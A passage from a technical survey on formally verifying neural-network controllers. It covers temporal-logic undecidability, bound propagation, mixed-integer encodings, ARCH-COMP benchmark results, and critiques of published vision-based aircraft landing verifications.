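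The example also shows a gap in the published proof. Hosseini and colleagues use the lemma that if an algorithm can decide two formulas separately, it can also decide their "or". In the example, "every aircraft is in the gate at step 1" and "every aircraft is in the gate at step 2" are both false, yet every aircraft is in the gate at step 1 or step 2. The verdicts on the two formulas therefore do not determine the verdict on their "or". The theorem is still correct, because the solver can handle the whole formula and all the steps in one problem, as described above.

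### Why no algorithm decides full LTL

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will halt. A piecewise-linear loop can simulate any Turing machine, so an algorithm that decided "eventually" properties for every such loop would also solve the halting problem, and therefore no such algorithm exists.

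The imitation works by storing the tape as two stacks of bits, one for each side of the machine's reading head. A single number x can hold a whole stack:

- The empty stack is x = 0.
- To push a bit b, replace x with x/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To read the top bit, compute ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3).
- To pop the top bit b, replace x with 4x − (2b + 1).

For example, pushing 0 and then 1 gives 1/4 and then 13/16. Reading 13/16 gives 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, the bit pushed last, and popping that bit returns the stack to 3.25 − 3 = 1/4. Choosing the next instruction also takes only sums and ReLUs, so a ReLU network can carry out one instruction per time step. One more variable, halted, changes from 0 to 1 when the machine halts, so the loop satisfies ◇(halted ≥ 1) exactly when the machine halts.

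Hosseini and colleagues give a shorter argument in the extended version of their paper. In their loop, the network's output becomes the next state. They cite earlier results that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines and that no algorithm can decide whether such a network's output ever exceeds a given constant between 0 and 1.

A footnote there points out a mistake in an earlier proof for networks without memory. That proof uses ReLUs to build a function with a jump, but ReLU networks are continuous. The stack encoding doesn't need a jump. A non-empty stack has a value below 1/2 if its top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 if its top bit is 1. No stack has a value in between, so the network's output can change gradually there. The loop's state can carry both stacks, so the network needs no memory of its own, and the earlier conclusion is still true.

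The theorem does not rule out a proof for a particular aircraft. In the toy loop, a ranking function proves ◇(h ≤ 0) in a few lines. The theorem's encoding relies on unlimited precision. Each stack bit takes two binary digits, and a 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant ones, so it can hold a stack of about 26 bits. A gust that shifts the state slightly at every step would also scramble the bits deeper in the stack. Undecidability explains why verification tools for full LTL sometimes have to return "unknown". For bounded formulas, the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

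### Propagating bounds

The method that needs the least computation is what Hosseini and colleagues call bound propagation through time. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable, including the network's memory, and updates these bounds one step of the loop at a time. If the final bounds satisfy the inequality, it holds. Otherwise the method returns "unknown".

The small recurrent network mentioned in the first section shows where the precision goes. At each step it receives two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, which may change from step to step, and computes

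y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0.

Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so bound propagation gives an upper bound of 1 on y₁ − y₂. The upper bound on z therefore rises by 1 per step and exceeds 2 at step 3.

The bound of 1 combines the largest y₁ with the smallest y₂, which never occur together. y₁ is 1 only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and then y₂ is also 1. The difference y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ if x₂ ≥ x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. It is never positive, so z is always 0.

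Bound propagation can also use linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers, which keeps some of the connection between y₁ and y₂. The difference s = x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, and on that range ReLU(s) is at most (s + 1)/2. Therefore

y₁ − y₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 1/2 − (3/2)x₁ − (1/2)x₂ ≤ 1/2.

The bound on z now rises by 1/2 per step, so the better method proves z ≤ 2 up to step 4, two steps further than before. The bound still grows, although the true value of z never changes.

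The printed algorithm has an error in its final check. It tests an inequality twice, once with all the lower bounds and once with all the upper bounds. Take the condition "below the glide path", h − 0.05s ≤ 0, with h between 0 and 50 metres and the distance s between 0 and 1,000 metres. Both tests give 0, so the algorithm returns "true". But an aircraft at h = 50 and s = 0 is 50 metres too high. The correct test uses the upper bound for variables with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for those with a negative one. The error does not affect the experiments, because bound propagation settled only tilt limits there, and these involve a single variable.

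### Encoding the network exactly

The exact method, recursive mixed-integer linear programming, gives every ReLU a variable δ that is either 0 or 1. For y = ReLU(z), with z between −M and M, the standard constraints are

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ.

These constraints force y = z when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. The paper prints the condition as y = δz, which is not linear because it multiplies two variables. Once every δ is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve, but there are many ways to fix them. A network with 64 ReLU neurons has 640 of these variables over ten steps, which allows 2^640 combinations, or about 5 × 10^192. Solvers avoid trying most of them, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

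### Using the bounds to remove cases

Bound propagation can shorten the exact calculation even when its own answer is "unknown". If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is never negative, its output equals its input, and if they show that the input is never positive, its output is always 0. In both cases the solver no longer needs a δ for that neuron. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

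In the recurrent network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ = x₁ + x₂. This removes one of the three 0/1 variables at each step. By step 3, the number of combinations falls from 512 to 64.

In the toy landing loop, the bounds simplify the early steps most and later steps progressively less. The loop's two neurons receive h and h − 10. The crude intervals from the first section put the height between 30 and 40 metres at step 0, between 10 and 40 at step 1, and between −30 and 60 at step 2. At steps 0 and 1, neither neuron's input can be negative, so the solver can drop four variables, one for each neuron at each step. At step 2, both inputs could be positive or negative, so the solver must keep both variables.

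### Cart-pole and pendulum

Hosseini and colleagues tested these methods on small simulated control problems from Gymnasium, a standard collection. They trained recurrent networks for each problem and replaced the trigonometric functions in the physics with piecewise-linear approximations, so the verdicts apply to the approximated physics. Each check had a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

In the cart-pole problem, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced. The requirement was that the pole's tilt stays below one of four limits (4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees) and the cart stays within 1 unit of the centre forever. The algorithm looks for an inductive invariant in two ways. It collects the states reachable from the start until no new ones appear, and it starts from the set of all states and repeatedly applies one step of the loop to it.

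According to the paper, a network with two layers of 16 neurons balances the pole forever within all four limits, and the proofs took 5 to 12 seconds. A single layer of 16 neurons violated every limit, and the checks took less than 3 seconds each. For a layer of 32 neurons, the algorithm found one proof in 41 seconds, two searches ran out of time, and another took 7,571 seconds.

The table's column headings are probably in reverse order. The table lists the 41-second proof under the limit of 4.5 degrees and a timeout under 18 degrees. But a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 18, so the same invariant proves both. Swapping the headings would also remove similar contradictions for the other two networks.

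A second problem would remain: for three of the four limits, the proof for the two-layer network doesn't fit the state space that the paper describes. These proofs came from the set of all states, in the algorithm's first round, when it accepts a proof only if every possible state meets the requirement. But the paper's state space includes cart positions up to 4.8 units from the centre, which violate the 1-unit limit. Checking the set one step later wouldn't help, since a cart can't cross most of the track in one step.

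The printed algorithm also never checks the initial states. In the toy loop, it would return "true" for □(h ≤ 35), although some aircraft start at 40 metres. Adding a check at step 0 fixes this.

For "eventually", the researchers used a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. Its tip had to get within 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 or 0.01 of the highest point. The search covered up to 20 steps, which is one second of motion at Gymnasium's usual step of 0.05 seconds. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases.

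The search took much longer on larger networks. For the strictest target, searching to step 20 took 183 seconds with 10 neurons and 6,012 seconds with 20 neurons. With two layers of 10 neurons, the search timed out.

### Lunar Lander

The experiment closest to an aircraft landing uses Lunar Lander, a two-dimensional simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Wind makes its motion uncertain. The network has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. Its inputs are the craft's position, its tilt and whether each leg touches the ground, but no speeds.

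However, the requirement was not a landing. Hosseini and colleagues checked ○^t (|θ| < ε), which limits the tilt θ at one particular step t. They used limits of 6, 9 and 18 degrees and every t from 1 to 10. They compared their method with RNSVerify, a tool from 2019 that unrolls the recurrent network into one large network without memory, and with the exact encoding that Hosseini and Lomuscio published in 2023. The ranges cover the three tilt limits:

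| Step t | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | up to 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 8 | over 10,000 s | 336–394 s | 193–287 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

The 2019 method ran out of time from step 6 onwards. The 2025 method is almost instant at steps 1 and 2, where bound propagation alone is enough. It is 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as the 2023 method from step 4 to step 8, and 3.5 to 4.1 times as fast at step 10. The paper claims a roughly tenfold speed-up at larger steps, which these figures do not support.

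Lunar Lander normally runs at 50 steps per second, so ten steps cover a fifth of a second. Its episodes can last up to 1,000 steps, and a landing typically takes a few hundred. Between steps 5 and 10, the check's running time grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 per step. If it kept growing by a factor of 1.5, checking step 20 would take about six hours and checking step 40 more than two years. This extrapolation is rough, but at any plausible growth rate near 1.5, checking as far as touchdown would take too long to be practical.

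In the experiment with agents and landmarks from the previous section, the running time grew almost exponentially with t. At t = 9, the largest value, the nested formulas cover steps up to 18.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Over-approximation avoids the exponential search, but its sets can grow too large to prove anything. In the toy loop, the next height is h − ReLU(h) + ReLU(h − 10), and interval arithmetic treats the three copies of h as unrelated. While both neurons are active, the computed interval therefore triples in width at each step, although the real width stays at 10 metres. After that, the computed width roughly doubles per step. By step 4, when every aircraft is on the ground, the computed interval runs from −200 to 210 metres. By step 10, it extends more than 12 kilometres in both directions.

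The shape of the sets causes a second kind of error. Suppose a loop only rotates its two state variables by 45 degrees per step. A square of states then turns but keeps its size. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the tilted square in a box with sides √2 times as long, then rotate that larger box at the next step. After ten steps, the sides are 32 times too long.

A simple model shows why some long calculations succeed anyway. Let w be the width of the computed set. The loop multiplies the width by a factor L per step, and replacing the curved parts of the system with straight lines adds an error roughly proportional to w²:

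w(t+1) = L·w(t) + a·w(t)²

If the controller pulls trajectories together, L is less than 1 and the outcome depends on the starting width. With L = 0.9 and a = 0.01, a set of width 9 shrinks to 8.91 after one step and keeps shrinking. A set of width 11 grows to 11.11 and then faster and faster, because a wider set produces a larger error, which widens the set further. The real trajectories behave the same way in both cases.

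In this model, splitting the width-11 set in half solves the problem, since each half's width is well below 10. With more variables, splitting takes a lot of computation. Halving the range of each of four variables produces 16 smaller sets, and halving each range again produces 256.

### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, has a category for physical systems with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 benchmarks. All four over-approximate the reachable states using more refined sets than boxes. CORA, for instance, uses sets described by polynomials, which preserve information about how the variables depend on each other.

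Every requirement in the competition has a deadline. The table gives each horizon in seconds and in controller steps, along with CORA's results:

| Benchmark | Requirement | Horizon | CORA's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s, 50 steps | Proved |
| Cart on a spring | Stay in a box | 20 s, 20 steps | Proved |
| Same cart, two other networks | Reach a target set | 5 s, 10 steps | Both proved |
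| Unicycle | Reach a target set | 10 s, 50 steps | Proved |
| VerticalCAS | Stay clear of another aircraft | 10 s, 10 steps | 3 cases proved, 5 refuted |
| Single pendulum | Stay in an angle range from 0.5 s on | 1 s, 20 steps | Proved |
| Double pendulum, two networks | Stay in a box | 1 s or 0.4 s, 20 steps | 1 unknown, 1 refuted |
| Airplane | Limit sideways drift and body angles | 2 s, 20 steps | Refuted |
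| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe set | 3 s, 30 steps | Proved |
| Quadrotor | Settle at a set altitude | 5 s, 50 steps | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | Keep to a speed limit | 40 s, 40 steps | Unknown |
| Navigation, two networks | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 6 s, 30 steps | Both proved |
| Cart-pole | Be balanced from 8 s to 10 s | 10 s, 500 steps | Proved for smaller initial ranges |

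None of the benchmarks models a landing, but the airplane benchmark has the most similar physics, with 12 state variables for position, speed, orientation and rotation. Its requirement covers only two seconds of flight. CORA refuted the requirement within 7 seconds by finding a simulated flight that violates it, then confirming the violation with a sound calculation.

With an initial sink rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved VerticalCAS safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and unsafe if the pilot chooses the worst. This matches the near miss that Akintunde and colleagues found, which also came from the weakest permitted pull-up.

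The number of steps alone does not determine the difficulty. CORA followed the cart-pole for 500 steps in 227 seconds but failed on docking at 40 steps. The docking physics is linear and the simulated trajectories look stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the computed set explodes over time. The initial ranges are wide, at 36 metres for each of the two position coordinates, and the network has two layers of 256 neurons with curved activation functions. In the model above, these correspond to a large w and a large a.

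The same explanation fits a restriction on the cart-pole proof, which holds only after CORA's developers shrank each of the four initial ranges to 40 per cent of its length. The smaller set covers 0.4^4, or less than 3 per cent, of the original initial states. Covering all of them with sets of that size would take at least 40 such calculations, since 1/0.4^4 is just over 39.

The cart-pole's 500 steps are about as many as the modelled 50-metre descent needs to touch down and stop, so the length of the horizon alone does not rule out verification. But the cart-pole's controller continually pulls every trajectory towards the same point, which keeps the sets small. The landing controller keeps the aircraft's height close to the glide path, but any uncertainty about its position along the runway persists until touchdown.

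*ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021), which covered three tools and seven benchmarks, used the same horizons for cruise control, the cart on a spring, the unicycle and VerticalCAS. The organisers keep benchmarks fixed partly to compare tools over time, so the tools may have improved even though the horizons haven't changed. But success on these benchmarks still covers only 10 to 50 steps.

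### Training networks that are easier to verify

A designer who can choose the network can choose one that is easier to verify. The navigation benchmark tests how much this helps, using a small robot that has to drive past an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Sasaki and colleagues describe two networks for this task, both with two layers of 64 neurons. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the first, using individual states to update the weights. For the second, each update used a set of states around the given one, so that training took account of how the network responds to uncertainty.

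CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and had to split the initial set repeatedly. It verified the second network in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times as fast. In the error model, a network whose commands change little between neighbouring states lowers both L and a, so the computed sets stay narrow without splitting. This comparison covers one pair of networks on one task, so the speedup may differ for others.

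The same idea could help exact methods. If training keeps more neurons firmly active or inactive over the relevant states, bound propagation can remove more 0/1 variables before the solver starts. The designer of a landing system would have to plan for this from the beginning, because training this way changes the network and any earlier test results would no longer apply.

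## What a published landing verification specified and what it checked

When Shoouri and colleagues first presented their landing system in 2021, they knew of no earlier attempt to verify or falsify a camera-guided one. In 2022, Santa Cruz and Shoukry published NNLander-VeriF, a framework for proving such a system correct. The paper is a useful test case for choosing between the logics because its problem statement covers LTL formulas over infinite trajectories, while its experiment checks a bounded formula.

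### The camera as a neural network

Network verifiers accept a network and a set of inputs, so the framework first represents the camera as a network too. The controller's 16 × 16 image shows only the two long edges of the runway. A pixel is 1 if one of these edges passes through it and 0 otherwise.

A ReLU network can only compute piecewise-linear functions, but projecting a scene onto a camera image requires dividing by distance. Santa Cruz and Shoukry move this division into a change of coordinates. They replace altitude, position and pitch in the state with the image coordinates of the two ends of a runway edge. The near end is ζ₁ pixels across and ζ₂ pixels down, and the far end is at ζ₃ and ζ₄. A fifth number, ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, is the only product the next step needs.

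For each pixel, the network tests whether the runway edge crosses any of the pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the test compares signs. Two numbers a and b have opposite signs exactly when |a| + |b| − |a + b| is greater than 0. For 3 and 2 this gives 3 + 2 − 5 = 0, and for 3 and −2 it gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a ReLU network can do the whole calculation, with weights that follow from the geometry and need no training. This takes 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or 34,816 for the whole image, compared with 256 in the controller, which has two layers of 128.

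This network's images can't match the camera's exactly, although the paper describes them as the same. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output can't jump from 0 to 1 as a camera pixel does. When a and b have different signs, the test returns twice the smaller of |a| and |b|, which falls gradually to 0 as the line moves off the pixel. The proof therefore covers a controller that receives some faint pixels where the real camera gives only black or white.

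### A finite-state model of the flight

Connecting the camera network to the controller gives a single network that maps the aircraft's state to a pitch command. The framework then divides the ranges of ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃, each from 0 to 16 pixels, into 16 intervals apiece, giving 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. Three coordinates are enough because the modelled aircraft has only three state variables.

Each cell becomes one state of a finite-state model. To find which cells can follow a given cell, the framework calculates one time step from the cell's centre. An aircraft that starts elsewhere in the cell ends up nearby, so the model should allow a move to every cell within some distance δ of the result. If δ is large enough, the model contains every real flight, along with some that never happen. Any LTL formula true of all paths through the model is then true of the aircraft.

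How large δ must be depends on μ, the largest difference between the network's command at the centre of a cell and its command anywhere else in that cell. Calculating μ exactly is NP-hard, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry consider the available upper bounds too loose. They therefore work backwards:

1. Choose a small μ, build the finite-state model for it, and check the formula on the model.
2. Repeat with larger values until the formula fails. The largest value that passes is μ_max.
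3. For each cell, ask a network verifier whether every command in the cell is within μ_max of the command at the centre.

If the answer is yes for every cell, the closed loop satisfies the formula. If it is no for some cell, the proof fails, but the aircraft may still be safe. The printed algorithm returns "unsafe" in this case, but it should return "unknown".

The printed algorithm also has two errors that make it unsound. The loop in step 2 stops only after the formula has failed, and step 3 then uses the failing value of μ or a larger one. In step 3, each cell's result overwrites the previous one, so a network counts as safe if it passes in the last cell, even if it fails in the other 4,095. Both errors are easy to fix, and the program used in the experiment may not contain them.

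### The experiment

Santa Cruz and Shoukry trained the controller to imitate recorded flights. They built finite-state models for seven values of μ, from 0.1 to 1.1 radians per second, where μ limits how far commands within a cell can differ from the command at its centre. Building and checking one model took 2,000 seconds for the smallest value and 7,000 seconds for the largest. They chose μ_max = 1.1, which allows a difference of up to 63 degrees per second. The network verifier took 76 seconds per cell on average, and they concluded that the network is safe.

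The paper reports running times for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500, at most 600 of the 4,096. At 76 seconds each, all 4,096 would take about 3.6 days, and the paper doesn't report running the rest. A proof needs a result for every cell that the model can reach within the horizon, because in an unchecked cell the network's commands could differ by any amount from those at the cell's centre.

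The formula is much narrower than the problem statement suggests:

| | Problem statement | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | Any LTL or bounded-time LTL formula | □¬unsafe |
| Trajectories | Infinite | First 20 steps |
| Examples | The touchdown and runway formulas | One unsafe state: z = 800 m, h = 200 m, θ = 1 radian |

Twenty steps cover two seconds, or at most 50 metres of flight. The landing shown in the paper's camera images takes about 1,000 steps. The experiment tests neither of the two example formulas.

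The aircraft can reach the unsafe state within the 20-step horizon only if it starts within 50 metres of it. The flight in the camera images starts about 825 metres away, and the aircraft would need at least 330 steps to get there, so □≤20 ¬unsafe is true from that starting point whatever the network does. The paper doesn't give the initial states for its check.

### Does the grid contain the unsafe state?

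The estimates in this subsection and the next follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

In the camera model, the near end of the runway appears F·h/z pixels vertically from the middle of the image, where F is the focal length in pixels. For the unsafe state, this is F/4. The edge of the image is 8 pixels from the middle, so the grid contains the unsafe state only if F is at most 32. With the stated focal length of 400 millimetres, that requires an image sensor at least 20 centimetres wide. The paper doesn't give the sensor's width. On a 36-millimetre sensor, a common size in photography, the near end would be 44 pixels from the middle. The unsafe state would then be outside the grid, so no path through the model could reach it.

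If the sensor is that wide, the grid barely separates one pitch from another. Tilting a real camera moves everything in the image, but in the paper's model the near end of the runway stays fixed. So ζ₁ and ζ₂ contain no information about pitch. ζ₃ does, but with F at most 32 it stays between 7.6 and 8 for every pitch within 57 degrees of level. The same cell therefore contains both steeply climbing and diving aircraft.

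### How far one cell spreads in one step

The paper gives a formula for δ. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a speed of 25 m/s, it comes to

δ ≈ 3.13 d + 2.35 μ,

where d is the distance from the centre of the cell to its furthest point. For a cell one pixel wide, d is √0.75, or 0.87 pixels. With μ = 1.1, δ is about 5.3 pixels. The cells that can follow a single cell then extend 10.6 pixels along each axis, on a grid that is only 16 pixels wide. With μ = 0.1 they still extend 5.9 pixels.

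Most of this spread comes from the formula rather than the aircraft's motion. The factor 3.13 is √8·e^0.1, so even with a time step of zero, when nothing moves, the formula would multiply every distance by √8, or about 2.83. The paper also derives the formula from distances between physical states but applies it to pixel coordinates without accounting for how the change of coordinates stretches those distances.

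With cells spreading this fast, the model should be able to reach almost any cell from almost any other in about three steps. □¬unsafe should then fail well before step 20, yet the paper reports that it passed. Perhaps the unsafe state was outside the grid, or the program used a tighter bound than the printed one. The program may also have left out moves that the method requires, in which case the result is not a proof.

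### Why "eventually" suffers more than "always"

Even a perfectly calculated finite-state model can violate an "eventually" property that the aircraft satisfies. Suppose the model divides altitude into layers of 10 metres, and the aircraft descends steadily at 3 degrees. It loses 0.131 metres per step, so it needs about 76 steps to cross a layer, and most steps end in the layer where they began. The model must therefore allow a move from each layer to itself as well as to the one below. This makes ◇ground false in the model, because one path stays between 40 and 50 metres forever, although no aircraft flies like this.

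The formula □(h ≤ 50) is still true in the model, because the spurious path never goes above 50 metres. A spurious path makes an "always" formula false only if it reaches a bad state, but it can make an "eventually" formula false just by avoiding the target, which a single loop in the model allows. Adding a deadline doesn't help, because the path that stays in one layer also violates ◇≤k ground for every k.

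Smaller cells remove the loops only if the aircraft leaves its cell at every step. Here that would require layers thinner than 0.131 metres and a smaller δ. With the printed formula for δ, nearly every cell can be its own successor.

A ranking argument is a better remedy. If a separate proof guarantees a descent of at least 2 degrees, as in the earlier ranking example, the aircraft can't spend more than about 115 steps in one layer. The verifier can then exclude all paths that stay longer, which makes ◇ground true in the model.

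### Extending the check to all time

The 20-step horizon was unnecessary for checking □¬unsafe. A program can start with the cells that contain initial states, add every cell that can follow one of them, and repeat until no new cells appear. This takes at most 4,095 rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one cell. The model therefore has a completeness threshold. Even if every cell could follow every other, there would be fewer than 17 million moves to search, which takes seconds.

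The resulting set of cells is an inductive invariant if no move leads out of the grid. If the set also contains no unsafe cells, and the network passes the query in each of its cells, the aircraft never enters the unsafe state.

The edge of the grid is a bigger obstacle for a landing, because the cells are defined by where the near end of the runway appears in the image. The near end slides out of the image as the aircraft approaches, and it is behind the camera once the aircraft has crossed the threshold. EASA's touchdown zone begins 60 metres past the threshold, so there is no cell for an aircraft that has landed in the right place. To check either of the paper's landing formulas, the framework would need different coordinates for the last part of the flight.

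### Whole approaches, with samples in the proof

Later studies cover a much longer stretch of flight, but parts of their arguments rely on samples. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a landing system in which a neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from these points and steers. The aircraft flies the 2.3-kilometre approach at 10 m/s, which takes nearly four minutes.

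The requirement is a sequence of shrinking boxes that lead down to the touchdown area, one box for each time step. In LTL this is a bounded formula:

box₀ ∧ ○box₁ ∧ ○○box₂ ∧ …

An aircraft that stays in its box at every step also reaches the touchdown area, so the formula covers both safety and arrival. The formula is stricter than ◇≤k because an aircraft that flies the right path slightly too slowly can violate it.

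The perception software is too complex for current network verifiers. Li and colleagues therefore replace it with a "perception contract", which gives a range of possible position estimates for each true state of the aircraft. The argument then has two parts:

- *Correctness*: the aircraft stays in the boxes whichever estimates from these ranges it receives.
- *Conformance*: the real software always returns an estimate within the range.

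The contract's ranges were fitted to 40,000 simulated images with different brightness and sun angles. An algorithm then computes which states the aircraft can reach. If any of these states lie outside the boxes, it splits the initial states into smaller sets, discards the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and fits a new contract. After 12 rounds, it had established correctness for approaches that start within a region of 10 × 10 × 4 metres. The discarded conditions included one in which sun glare hid the runway's key points.

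Li and colleagues could only estimate conformance, which makes it the weak part of the verification. The contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. In 30 further simulated approaches it contained 29,590 of about 30,000, an average of nearly 14 misses per approach. The theorem assumes no misses, so it does not apply to an average approach. All 30 approaches still stayed in the boxes, but under the discarded lighting conditions eight out of ten left them.

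For a larger region of 30 × 10 × 40 metres, the algorithm found a set of starting positions and lighting conditions that it predicted would fail, and all 30 simulated approaches from that set left the boxes.

*Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Bansal, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a small tilt-rotor aircraft that lands on a rooftop helipad. The aircraft must be inside the landing region 100 seconds after the start and must not touch an obstacle before then. As in the strictest version of reach-avoid, all trajectories must be in the landing region at the same moment. This requirement matters little here, because an aircraft that lands early can wait on the pad.

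The researchers report that the aircraft meets the requirement in all five scenarios. In two of these, a neural network finds the helipad in the camera image. In the other three, the aircraft receives the position directly, with or without an error. In each scenario, the tool computes the reachable states from only 10 simulated flights, and its guarantee is probabilistic. Ten successful flights alone would rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The researchers had removed, by hand, occasional runs in which the simulation became unstable.

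In two of the scenarios, over-approximation makes an "always" requirement hard to verify. Another aircraft hovers between the landing aircraft and the helipad, and the landing aircraft would pass it on different sides depending on where in the usual range it started. A set that encloses all these routes also encloses the hovering aircraft, so the analysis would report a collision even though every route is safe. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by choosing a smaller range of starting positions, from which the landing aircraft always passes behind the other one.

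*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the error in the position estimate always takes the most harmful value within fixed limits, rather than using samples. For each state, it computes how close the vehicle could then come to failure before a final time T, so this guarantee also covers only a limited period. Its aircraft example is taxiing along a centre line, not landing.

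### Guarantees for single images

Other studies prove properties of the camera's part of the control loop. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, reuse their camera network to check position estimates. They divide the possible positions into 27 regions and compute which pixels the runway can occupy in images taken from each region. When an image arrives, a filter determines which region it came from. If another, unverified network estimates a position outside that region, the filter replaces the estimate with the region's centre.

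The method works on images of 640 × 480 pixels, compared with 16 × 16 in the earlier paper, and takes about 20 minutes of preparation per region. The test used a real camera and a model runway 30 centimetres long. The guarantee assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no noise affects the pixels near the runway. It limits the error of each estimate but does not cover the aircraft's flight path.

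*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also works one image at a time, computing a set of positions and orientations that could have produced the image. For all 100 random views from a simulated landing aircraft, the set contained the true position and orientation. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents data sets for vision-based landing, cites similar robustness guarantees for networks that find key points on the runway.

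Such guarantees have no horizon because they don't involve a trajectory. But a proven limit on the estimation error for every state would give the perception contracts of Li and colleagues what they lack. In practice, even the perception stage often has weaker evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that assurance for a neural network often comes down to testing it on data held back from training. According to the aviation software standard DO-178C, testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

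In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) bound how each pixel can change as objects in the scene move, then pass these bounds through the controller and the physics to obtain the reachable states. They say that NNLander-VeriF provides formal guarantees about its images but handles only one kind of change, a rotation combined with a shift. Their method lets each object move separately. They tested it on a cart-pole, a pendulum and a two-link arm, but not on a landing.
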